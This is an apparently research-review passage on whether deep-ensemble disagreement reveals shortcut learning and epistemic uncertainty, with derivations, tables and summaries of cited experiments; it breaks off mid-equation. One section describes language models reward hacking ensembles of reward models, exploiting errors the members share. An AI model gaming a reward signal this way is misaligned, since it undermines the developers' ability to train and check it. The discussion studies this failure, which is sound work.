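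In this example, a threshold on the variance of the raw outputs would catch both inputs, since that variance is exactly zero on the training inputs. This would be harder with photographs, because every new photograph differs from the training set in many harmless ways. A larger $\alpha$ also increases disagreement. At $\alpha = 1$, an ensemble of five contains at least one correct member on the conflicting input about 87% of the time. But the average over many members is still 0.8, so the ensemble's answer does not improve.

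### Where the example stops resembling a deep network

The example uses squared error, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which never reaches zero. The weights within the span therefore keep growing, while the leftover initial part stays the same size. If training stops when every member gives the training labels a probability of 0.98, about 5% of members are correct on the conflicting input at $\alpha = 1$, down from 34%. Further training reduces this share towards zero. About 34% of members still dissent on $(0, -1)$.

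A more basic difference is that the linear model is given its two features, while a deep network has to construct its own, and the initial weights affect how it does so. Larger initial weights are therefore not a dependable remedy. Raising $\alpha$ tenfold makes a third of the members right in the linear example, but when Shah and colleagues made the initial weights of real networks ten times larger, the networks still used only the simplest feature.

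The link to correct Bayesian uncertainty is also weaker outside simple models. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) shows that in linear regression on random features, ensemble variance measures the expected difference between a member and a single larger model. This variance matches a Bayesian variance, up to scale, only under strong independence assumptions about the features. Conversely, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) finds that uncertainty about the weights can remain even when the data determine which function the network computes.

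The importance of the average does carry over. Members can vary a good deal and still agree on the class if what they have in common pushes them far enough to one side of the decision boundary.

### Shared error leaves no trace in the members' outputs

Suppose the error of member $j$ is $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all members and the $u_j$ are independent of $c$ and of one another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compare two quantities for an ensemble of $M$ members:

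$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{M}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{M-1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

Here, disagreement is the variance among the members' outputs. The shared error $c$ remains in full in the error of the average but does not affect the disagreement.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation from the members' outputs alone can detect the error they share. If the true value rises by some amount and every member's error falls by the same amount, the outputs stay the same but the shared error changes. Detecting it therefore requires outside evidence, such as true labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

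### Visible and invisible error

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how much of a model's error is shared, for models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The average loss $L(q)$ of a model $q$ is the sum of the irreducible loss $E$, which comes from the randomness of text itself, and the reducible loss, which is the average divergence of $q$ from the true probabilities. The reducible loss equals the epistemic uncertainty if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested calibration by applying a simple correction to the probabilities of 45 public models, which improved the loss by less than 0.34%.

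They combine $S$ members by averaging their log probabilities:

$$q^{G}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_{s=1}^{S} q_s(y)^{1/S},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\log q^{G}(y) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl(-\log q_s(y)\bigr) + \log Z.$$

The left side is the ensemble's loss when the next token is $y$, and the sum is the average loss of its members. The ensemble's loss is thus lower by $-\log Z$, whichever token comes next. This quantity is zero if the members agree and positive otherwise. Its average over inputs is the spread $\rho$, and with $\bar L$ for the members' average loss, the reducible loss splits into

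$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L(q^{G}) - E}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

Computing the visible part requires only the members' predictions. The invisible part is the error left after combining the members, and measuring it requires the true answers and an estimate of $E$.

For the mallard, each of the five networks gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.02, a loss of 3.91 nats. The spread is zero, so the entire loss is invisible. If three members instead give "landbird" probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.02, their average loss is 2.61 nats, of which 1.08 are visible. In the linear example, where the loss is squared error, the visible part is the variance. On the conflicting input at $\alpha = 0.1$, this is about 1% of the members' average squared error.

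### How the visible share changes with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 pairs or small groups of public language models, and also their own small models, which predict text one character at a time. Both parts of the error shrink as the number of parameters $N$ grows. The visible part falls roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the model family. The invisible part falls faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. In Pythia, a family of open research models, ten times as many parameters reduce the visible part by 37% and the invisible part by 48%.

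The share of the reducible error that shows up as disagreement therefore rises with model size, even though larger models disagree less. Extrapolating the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives a share of only 13% to 33%, so at least two thirds of the reducible error would still be common to all members.

The rise depends on the value of $E$, which nobody knows exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334. The trend would reverse in the public families only if $E$ were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family. They also measured each model's error against the predictions of a stronger language model, and the visible share again rose overall with size. In the largest public models tested, spread also predicted this error better than a single model's entropy did. This check would miss any mistakes that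 the stronger model shares with the smaller ones.

These results are encouraging for uncertainty in general, but less so for shortcuts. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues relate the invisible part of the error mainly to limited capacity, meaning that no network of the given size can match the true probabilities. A bigger network reduces that error. But the networks of Shah and colleagues had enough capacity to learn the harder features and still ignored them. An average over ordinary text could also improve while errors on rare conflicting examples stay the same.

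### Members that share early training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive. A cheaper way is late branching, in which members share one training run up to some point and then continue separately with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their small models. If members share the first $b$ of $T$ units of training, the fraction of the spread they lose, compared with fully independent members, is about

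$$0.857\,\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Branching halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread, and branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. Many practitioners go further and use LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to a finished model. Pairs made this way had a quarter to half the spread of pairs that branched from the same point and continued training all their weights.

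On ordinary text, pairs of networks that shared the first 0.5% of training kept at least 90% of their disagreement. This does not show that they would rely on different features when a shortcut is available, because the experiment measured only average disagreement. Even a brief shared start might lead both networks to the same feature, since the feature a network relies on seems to be settled early in training.

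Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to restore the lost spread by rewarding a late branch for disagreeing with its parent. The spread grew to 2.3–2.7 times its former size, but worse predictions cancelled 93% to 106% of the gain. The reward applied to the same training text the branch was learning to predict, so disagreeing often meant predicting badly. D-BAT and DivDis instead encourage disagreement on separate, unlabelled inputs.

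### Ensembles of reward models

Shared pretraining also limits ensembles of reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them, and developers train the language model to get high scores. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors, which is called reward hacking. An ensemble should make this harder if its members make different errors.

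Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) with T5, a family of Google language models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies from different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining. On data like their training data, all the reward models were about equally accurate.

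In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a post, and a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the original language model. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds. Different pretraining seeds therefore helped more than different fine-tuning seeds, though neither gain was large.

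Reward hacking continued even when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the human preference data. This happened with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Summaries became twice as long when the goal was quality, and shorter and less specific when the goal was factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves answers far from the decision boundary, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The linear example has the same pattern on its conflicting input.

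Many later ensembles share even more. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ten reward heads on a single language model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Sharing does not always reduce the benefit. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three heads on one model did about as well as three separate reward models. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) also finds gains when ten small reward models use the same fixed features. It attributes the gains to more cautious scoring, and they are smaller when fewer than 5% of the preference labels are wrong. These gains can occur even when members share errors, because averaging still reduces the noise that differs between members.

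Using models from different developers does not solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained on the average judgement of four models from different families. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell with longer training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) finds that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are more accurate.

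An ensemble helps less when its members' errors are correlated. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation $r$, then $M$ members reduce error variance as much as $M / (1 + (M-1)r)$ independent ones would. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In their tests, ensembles of five still picked slightly better answers than single models and overstated the quality of those answers less.

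### The Bayesian reply

A defender of ensembles can answer that Young's results apply to ensembles that nobody set up to be Bayesian. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show how to do it properly for linear models with normally distributed noise. A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights $\theta$, and the data turn it into a posterior. To draw one member from the posterior, first draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and add random noise to every training label, which gives $\tilde y_i$. Then choose the weights that minimise

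$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\tilde y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta \rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $\lambda$ is the prior variance of each weight. The last term anchors each member to its own draw from the prior. Repeating this with fresh draws gives an ensemble whose disagreement matches the correct posterior uncertainty.

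For deep networks, Osband and colleagues prefer a variant in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network. Training fits the sum to the data, and the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different away from the data. The method is no longer exact, but it worked well in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to find rewards. Only the agent with fixed random networks learned a task that required swinging up a pole and balancing it. Anchoring the weights themselves helped little. Osband and colleagues leave open which priors suit deep networks.

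For shortcuts, this method would correct the size of the disagreement by making it depend on a stated prior instead of an initialisation scale chosen for convenience. It would also prevent members from all settling on the same function just because training favours it. In the linear example, a prior standard deviation of 1 for both weights gives the same result as $\alpha = 1$. About a third of members get the conflicting input right, which is enough disagreement for a warning.

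However, the extra disagreement would appear on any input that differs from the training data, even in ways that do not matter for the label, whether or not a shortcut is involved. A deferral rule would then send a person many pictures with harmless differences, along with the mallard.

The average answer would not improve either, because the posterior average on the conflicting input is still 0.8. It would change sign only if the prior standard deviation of the core feature's weight were more than three times that of the shortcut's weight. Choosing such a prior requires knowing which feature is the core one, and the training data do not contain that information.

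## When members agree and when they do not: the measurements

In the linear example, the members agreed on the wrong class when the two features conflicted, and disagreed more often when the shortcut was absent. Experiments with real networks mostly fit this pattern, but their results seem contradictory unless we separate three situations. The shortcut can be helpful, like water behind a waterbird. It can be misleading, like the trees behind the mallard. Or it can be missing, as when a bird stands in front of a studio wall and no training picture had that kind of background.

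### Helpful shortcuts make members confident

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) measured how a shortcut changes an ensemble's uncertainty. They used small images of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes and made a second version with a white patch whose position depended on the class. They trained an ensemble of linear models on each version and computed the average entropy of the members' predictions, which was 1.04 without the patch and 0.107 with it.

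The patch therefore removed about 90% of the members' individual uncertainty, but it did not help with recognising the characters. A deep network trained on the patched images classified only about 8% of the original images correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while a network trained without the patch classified about 98% correctly.

This experiment shows how confident a shortcut can make each member, which is why a threshold on total entropy also fails to flag the mallard. It does not measure disagreement, because the usual decomposition treats average entropy as noise.

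### Misleading backgrounds

The most informative experiment on misleading shortcuts comes from a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026). Hidayat placed MNIST digits, as black silhouettes, on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the ten digit classes had its own $N$ background photographs, so the background alone predicts every training label, whatever $N$ is. But a network that relies on the background has to learn $10N$ photographs, so a larger $N$ makes the shortcut harder to learn.

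Hidayat tested the networks on images with the usual backgrounds (helpful), with the same backgrounds reassigned among the digits (misleading), and with photographs that appeared nowhere in training (missing). The main experiments used LeNet, a small image network, with squared-error loss and ensembles of up to eight members. Accuracy with helpful backgrounds stayed high throughout. The other results varied a great deal:

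| Loss | Test backgrounds | $N$ | One network | Eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | misleading | 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| Squared error | new | 4 | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| Squared error | misleading | 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| Cross-entropy | misleading | 8 | 38.2% | 37.3% |

With very few backgrounds per digit, networks chose the digit indicated by the background almost 100% of the time, and ensembling did not change this. Hidayat did not measure disagreement, but at such a high rate the networks could rarely have disagreed. If two networks each follow the background on 99% of images, they must give the same answer on at least 98%.

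The two rows for $N = 4$ are the clearest evidence that misleading and missing shortcuts differ. Both come from the same kind of ensemble trained on the same kind of data. Averaging eight members raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the backgrounds were misleading and by 21.9 when they were new. The members must have made more varied mistakes on the new backgrounds, since averaging cannot correct a mistake that all of them make with similar confidence. Hidayat warns that the two accuracies are not directly comparable because new backgrounds also change the images in other ways, but this matters less for the gain from averaging.

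At $N = 8$, an ensemble of eight gained 17.1 points over a single network on misleading backgrounds, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.4 to 26.8. Most of this gain came from adding a second network. Hidayat's choice of members for a small ensemble also affected accuracy most when $N$ was in this middle range. This suggests that some networks had learned to use the digit while others still relied heavily on the background. With 32 or more backgrounds per digit, a single network scored above 91%, so there was little left to gain.

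The share of predictions that followed the background also fell at $N = 8$, from 26.9% to 16.3%. The ensemble was right on 88.4% of the same images. Because 16.3% and 88.4% add up to more than 100%, some of the reassigned backgrounds must have matched the correct digit. A random reassignment would leave about one image in ten with a matching background. If that happened here, the ensemble followed a misleading background only about 7% of the time, compared with 19% for a single network.

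This success depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, eight members did no better than one at $N = 8$. The largest gain at any $N$ was 5.3 points, at $N = 16$, with a confidence interval that starts at 0.3. Larger networks also did worse. Two versions of a deeper design, the Wide ResNet, scored 13.0% and 26.6% at $N = 8$, compared with 71.3% for LeNet. Hidayat suggests that larger networks can memorise more backgrounds and so keep using the shortcut for longer. Pairs of the smaller Wide ResNet scored at most 2.5 points higher than a single network, which was within the margin of error.

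These results all come from one artificial dataset and one fixed training recipe. Hidayat also excluded Wide ResNets that failed to fit the task, which removed half the runs of the smaller version at $N = 64$. The thesis is good evidence that ensembling can weaken a shortcut even under complete correlation, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in practice, especially since the large gains disappeared with the usual loss.

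### When the seed chooses the feature

Murali and colleagues saw a similar middle range in a version of the dominoes with complete correlation in training. They ranked the features by difficulty, measured as the number of layers a network needed before its prediction settled. They then trained a ResNet-18 four times with different seeds and tested it with the shortcut half blanked out.

When the shortcut was an MNIST digit (2.2 layers on average) and the core feature was a piece of clothing (3.9 layers), accuracy was 50.8%, about chance, and varied little between seeds (standard deviation 3.0 points). When the shortcut was much harder than the clothing, accuracy was 99.0%. A patched character (1.1 layers) paired with an MNIST digit (2.2 layers) fell in between, with an average accuracy of 68.8% and a standard deviation of 20.0 points.

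Murali and colleagues explain that different seeds led to different features in this last case. An ensemble of those networks would probably disagree on images where the two halves conflict, and that disagreement would be a real warning. Shah and colleagues found the same effect with many equally simple coordinates, and here it appears in a standard image network. Four runs are few, though. The gap in difficulty was also only somewhat smaller than for the digit and the clothing, so it would be hard to predict whether a given shortcut would split the members.

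### Waterbirds and CelebA

An easy, direct test would be to train several networks on Waterbirds or CelebA and compute their mutual information on the minority-group images they get wrong. No published study appears to report this number. Existing studies instead report overall scores for ensembles, group scores for single networks, and other estimates of uncertainty.

*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) reports results for a plain ensemble on Waterbirds. When the test pictures had the same mix of backgrounds as the training pictures, the ensemble was 97.0% accurate, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 3.1 percentage points. On the standard, evenly split test set, accuracy fell to 85.0% and the calibration error rose to 14.9 points. This nearly equals the 15.0% error rate, which is what we would expect if the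 ensemble was almost certain even when it was wrong.

Confidence was still somewhat useful for finding errors. Without the 10% of pictures on which the ensemble was least confident, its accuracy was 88.4%, which implies that those pictures contained about 30% of its errors. However, these scores combine all four groups, and an ensemble's confidence depends on both the disagreement among its members and the uncertainty of each one.

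*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports results for each group separately, but only for single networks. In the worst group of CelebA, the network was more likely to be wrong the more confident it was. On Waterbirds, keeping only the more confident predictions sometimes raised worst-group accuracy a little and sometimes lowered it. These results make it plausible that several networks would be confidently wrong together, but they cannot confirm it.

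*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), however, uses a single network trained to estimate its own epistemic uncertainty. This uncertainty correlated with the true group labels on every dataset tested, and in a synthetic experiment the most uncertain examples clustered around the minority groups. If minority examples are usually more uncertain, an ensemble might also flag them.

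Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, help to explain how both findings can be true. They study active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next, usually those it is most uncertain about. In their mathematical model, the core feature averages $+1$ or $-1$ according to the label. The shortcut has the same average for most examples and the opposite one for the minority. A linear classifier gives the features positive weights $w_c$ and $w_s$, so for an example with label $y$ its average output is

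$$y\,(w_c + w_s) \ \text{ for the majority}, \qquad y\,(w_c - w_s) \ \text{ for the minority}.$$

The noise is the same in both groups, so minority examples lie closer to the decision boundary on average, and the classifier is less certain about them. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues prove this and use it to argue for labelling all the data from a source, such as the pictures from one region, when its average uncertainty is high.

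By the same formula, the extra uncertainty on minority examples disappears as the core feature's weight $w_c$ approaches zero, because a conflict between the features can lower the network's certainty only if the network uses the core feature to some extent. With $w_s = 9$ and $w_c = 1$, for example, the average output for $y = 1$ is 10 for the majority and $-8$ for the minority. The network is still slightly less certain on minority examples, but it gets most of them confidently wrong.

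Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues used Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network many times with different random units switched off. On Coloured MNIST, choosing the images with the highest entropy took about 350 labels to reach 60% worst-group accuracy. Random choice never reached it, so the uncertain images were more useful than average. But choosing images by source took only 67 labels, so the uncertainty of individual images was still a poor guide to which ones were useful. A deep ensemble could behave differently, because its members are trained separately, while the dropout runs all use one trained network.

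### Disagreement when the cue is missing

Wimmer and colleagues report that their ensembles disagreed far more after training with a strong shortcut than after training without one, which looks like the opposite of the mallard problem.

The researchers grouped the MNIST digits into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and trained ensembles of three small networks on 10,000 images. The shortcut was either the colour of the whole image, with red, green or blue indicating the class, or a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. It appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images and always matched the class when present. The remaining images were black and white. The test images were black-and-white zeros, which belong to none of the classes.

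With colour in 95% or 100% of the training images, mutual information on these zeros was close to its maximum and the three networks' average entropy was close to zero, meaning that the networks confidently chose three different classes. Without a shortcut, both quantities varied widely across zeros, and the networks disagreed completely on only a few.

The plots show only the 20% of zeros with the least confident predictions, so the disagreement may be less systematic than it looks. If three networks each picked one of three classes at random, all three picks would differ for $6/27$, or about 22%, of the images, which is enough to fill the plots. Wimmer and colleagues do report that the networks conflicted on virtually all zeros when the shortcut was perfect, but the plots would look much the same if the networks were guessing confidently and independently.

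The single pixel had a weaker effect. At 50% it made no visible difference, and at 95% the members disagreed more than without a shortcut but less than with colour. At 100% they disagreed at first, then began to agree again as training continued. Ensembles of five showed the same general pattern, with strong disagreement for colour and less for the pixel. Five members cannot split evenly over three classes, but a 2–2–1 split still gives 96% of the maximum.

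Another test used ordinary black-and-white digits from 1 to 9, which also lack the cue. Disagreement was lower than on the zeros, though it remained high among the least confident predictions when the colour shortcut was perfect. Accuracy on these digits shows how much the ensembles of three had learned about shape by the end of training:

| Cue in training | In 50% of images | In 95% | In 100% |
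|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 95% | 67% | 41% |
| Single pixel | 87% | 67% | 68% |

An ensemble trained without any cue scored 97%, and guessing would score 33%. The pixel figures are rough, with standard errors of 6 to 11 points.

These findings are compatible with the mallard problem because every test image lacked the colour cue. This explanation is an inference, since Wimmer and colleagues did not test misleading colours. One such test image would be a red 8, which has the colour of the class 1 to 3 but the shape of the class 7 to 9. Networks that score only 41% without colour can have learned little about shape, so all three would probably answer "1 to 3" with high confidence. Mutual information would then be close to zero, a possibility that Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge.

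One plausible reason a white digit splits such networks is that white in a colour image is normally a mixture of red, green and blue at full strength. A network that detects colours therefore receives strong evidence for all three classes at once, and its prediction depends on small differences between the weights, which depend on the seed. A red digit would give strong evidence for only one class.

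The result also complicates the use of disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs. Members of the ensembles that had learned the wrong feature disagreed more on the zeros than members of the ensemble that had learned shape. Someone who tested only on such images could conclude that the shortcut-trained ensembles were safer.

### Ordinary changes in the data

New data usually differ from the training set in subtler ways than a missing colour. Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement gives extra warning in such cases. They trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The new test sets included newly collected photographs of the same classes, photographs from another source, and images with added blur or fog.

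Disagreement, measured by variance, was higher on the changed data, consistent with the usual argument for ensembles. But the individual members were also less certain there, so Abe and colleagues compared familiar and changed images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The remaining difference in disagreement was only a few percentage points or within the statistical noise. Once the members' average uncertainty is known, their disagreement helps little in telling whether an image comes from the changed data.

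Exact Bayesian inference did not have this defect in a simpler setting where Abe and colleagues could compute it. Its variance was higher on unfamiliar inputs even after this adjustment. They advise caution about treating ensemble disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

They also found that ensembling improves much the same predictions as using a larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks had nearly the same overall score on CIFAR-10 as one wider network. The two models' per-image improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on newly collected images. Ensembles also had no special robustness. Their accuracy on changed data was what one would expect of a single network that did equally well on familiar data, even when the ensembles combined different architectures.

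This cannot be true of every kind of change. In Wimmer and colleagues' experiments, each member was confident about the black-and-white zeros, yet the members contradicted one another, so only their disagreement could give a warning. Abe and colleagues' finding applies to ordinary photographs and common kinds of image damage, where no strong cue suddenly goes missing. It is also weak evidence about misleading shortcuts, because their test sets did not single out images on which a shortcut was likely to fail.

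### Who benefits from an ensemble

Members can also disagree usefully about some groups of people and hardly at all about others, which average scores can hide. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of ten networks on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. In one task, the networks judged whether a person was under 40. Ensembling raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but it also added 2.2 points to the gap between the shares of men and women that the model assigned to the positive class.

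The ensemble correctly identified more men in the positive class than a single network did, but no more women. This effect did not appear in every task, and in some the gap between groups narrowed. Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the differences to predictive diversity, which they define as the average loss of the ensemble's members minus the loss of the ensemble. When predictive diversity differed greatly between groups, the benefit of ensembling did too.

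To test the explanation, Schweighofer and colleagues built images from two pictures of clothing, one above the other. For one group, both halves showed the same picture. For the other group, the halves showed different pictures from the same class, so members could rely on the top, the bottom or both. Ensembling helped only the group with two different pictures. In another experiment, they replaced the second picture with random noise and gradually made the picture clearer. As it became clearer, both the diversity and the difference in benefit between the groups increased.

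The study measures diversity separately for each group and label, which is the method shortcut research needs. However, its groups are not the minority groups of Waterbirds, and it does not show that a shortcut caused the differences between men and women. The clothing experiment is also limited because its two pictures are equally easy to use, like the coordinates of MS-5 but unlike a bird and its background.

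### Agreement without a shortcut

Members can also agree too much for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. A graph neural network processes connected data, such as molecules or road networks, by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports very little disagreement within ensembles of five such networks across eight datasets. In classification, mutual information, which measures this disagreement, rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. Ensembling raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 1%, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments.

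Their explanation is that the mixing makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. If all members fit the labelled nodes exactly, smooth predictions leave little room for them to differ elsewhere. Vieira and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_v \mathrm{Var}\,f(v) \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $f(v)$ is a member's prediction at node $v$, and the variance is over random seeds. The roughness of a set of predictions is the sum of squared differences between neighbours. $\rho$ is an upper limit on the members' average roughness, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least roughness that predictions can have while fitting the labels. $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones.

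In a row of three nodes with end labels 0 and 2, a middle prediction of $z$ gives a roughness of $z^2 + (2-z)^2$. The minimum roughness is 2, at $z = 1$, and $\lambda$ is also 2. If the members' average roughness is at most 2.5, the variance of their middle predictions is at most $(2.5 - 2)/2 = 0.25$. This bound holds even if the middle node's true value is far from 1.

Vieira and colleagues also checked whether the members had learned the same weights. When they averaged the members' weights into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, so the weights differed even though the predictions were nearly the same. On a road network with measured traffic speeds, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were so overconfident that its average loss was 2.39, compared with 1.37 for predicting the same mean and spread for every road.

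Too few examples of a class can have the same effect. *Not All Confusion Is Equal* (2026), a paper on recognising aircraft types, describes rare classes that every member of an ensemble mistakes for a similar, more common class. Mutual information is then close to zero for the classes with the least training data. The paper therefore adds a separate measure of how little the training examples have constrained each class.

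## Kinds of diversity, and which of them changes the feature used

If members trained from different seeds tend to share a shortcut, an obvious remedy is to reward them for being different. The hard part is choosing what should differ. Researchers have tried at least five things, and two bird classifiers could satisfy any of them while both still relied on the background:

| What differs between the two members | How both could still use the background |
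|---|---|
| Their weights | They compute the same function with the hidden units in another order |
| Their predictions on data like the training data | One is less confident, or gets some pictures wrong |
| Their input gradients, meaning which parts of the input they are sensitive to | One detects trees on the left, the other trees on the right |
| Their predictions on other data, which should be opposite | One reverses the background rule on the other data |
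| Their predictions on other data, which should be statistically independent | One gives the same answer for every picture in the other data |

So none of these conditions guarantees that a member uses the bird. A member will use it only if training finds the bird more easily than a way to satisfy the condition without it.

### Different weights

Weights are the easiest thing to vary without changing the feature a network uses. Reordering the hidden units leaves the output the same, and so does doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it. For this reason, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues decided against pushing weights apart in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021).

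Pagliardini and colleagues tested a 2017 method by Saito and colleagues that penalises similarity between the weights of two classifiers. They used domino images, each with a 0 or 1 above a 7 or 9, and both digits predicted the label in training. None of the four penalty strengths they tried produced a classifier that worked once the easier digit was random. The two classifiers share an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into features, and they can use the same information from it with different weights.

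### Different predictions on training-like data

Two members that predict different classes for the same labelled picture cannot both be right. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share $d$ of pictures on which they disagree therefore satisfies

$$d \le e_1 + e_2.$$

Members that are rarely wrong can only rarely disagree, and any further disagreement requires more errors.

The same conflict appears in the probabilities. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.98, so their average has a loss of 0.02 nats. Lowering one member's probability to 0.5 raises the mutual information from 0 to 0.26 bits, but also raises the loss of the average to 0.30 nats. Improving one member instead would add little diversity, because its probability can rise by at most 0.02.

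Disagreement on training-like pictures also has little to do with which feature a member uses. If bird type and background are completely correlated, a classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background agree on every such picture, so rewarding different answers there does not favour this pair over two classifiers that use the background.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, measured what such rewards do to accuracy. They trained 574 ensembles, nearly all with four members, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. To the usual loss they added one of four measures of disagreement on the training examples:

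- the variance of the members' probabilities for the correct class;
- the average divergence between each member and the rest of the ensemble;
- the mutual information $I$ used throughout this subject;
- the members' average loss minus the loss of the ensemble.

By changing the sign of the added term, they could either reward disagreement or penalise it. The effect depended on the size of the networks:

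| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rewarded | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no clear change in another 29% |
| Disagreement penalised | Worse in 56% of 82 | As good or better in 74% of 149 |

On the full ImageNet dataset, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with a moderate reward and to 70.2% with a strong one. The general pattern was the same on newly collected photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes.

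Small networks benefit from diversity because they are often wrong or unsure, and averaging corrects more of their errors when those errors are less alike. For example, three members that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, reach about 78% accuracy by majority vote. Large networks are mostly right and confident, so they have few errors to correct, and making their members differ can worsen many good predictions.

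To check this, Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which ensembles rewarded for disagreement disagreed most. An ordinary ensemble would have classified most of those images correctly. The same was true of small networks, but they made enough errors elsewhere for the reward to help. Only a reward that acted on mistakes alone would avoid the problem, and building one would require a perfect error detector.

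Two other results fit the explanation. Ensembles of large networks that predict quantities instead of classes can gain from diversity, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Diversity also harms ensembles of large classifiers less when they are trained with label smoothing, which discourages near-certain predictions.

Mixing architectures adds diversity without making the members worse. In more than 1,000 further ensembles, those with mixed architectures did slightly better than those with a single architecture and equally good members. Choosing more accurate members helped far more than mixing architectures, even though accurate members agree more with one another.

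The study provides less evidence about shortcuts than its title might suggest, because it included no shortcut benchmark and left out methods that diversify weights, features or gradients. It is strong evidence that disagreement on training-like data harms the performance of large classifiers, but it did not test whether the extra disagreement would extend to the mallard.

### Different input gradients

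An input gradient measures how much a network's output changes when each input value changes slightly, so its entry for a pixel the network ignores is zero. If two networks are sensitive to entirely different pixels, the dot product of their gradients is zero, so a large dot product suggests that they use the same part of the image.

Teney and colleagues turn this into a penalty. They train classifiers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ together to minimise

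$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{R}(g_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_{k} \nabla g_i(h^k) \cdot \nabla g_j(h^k).$$

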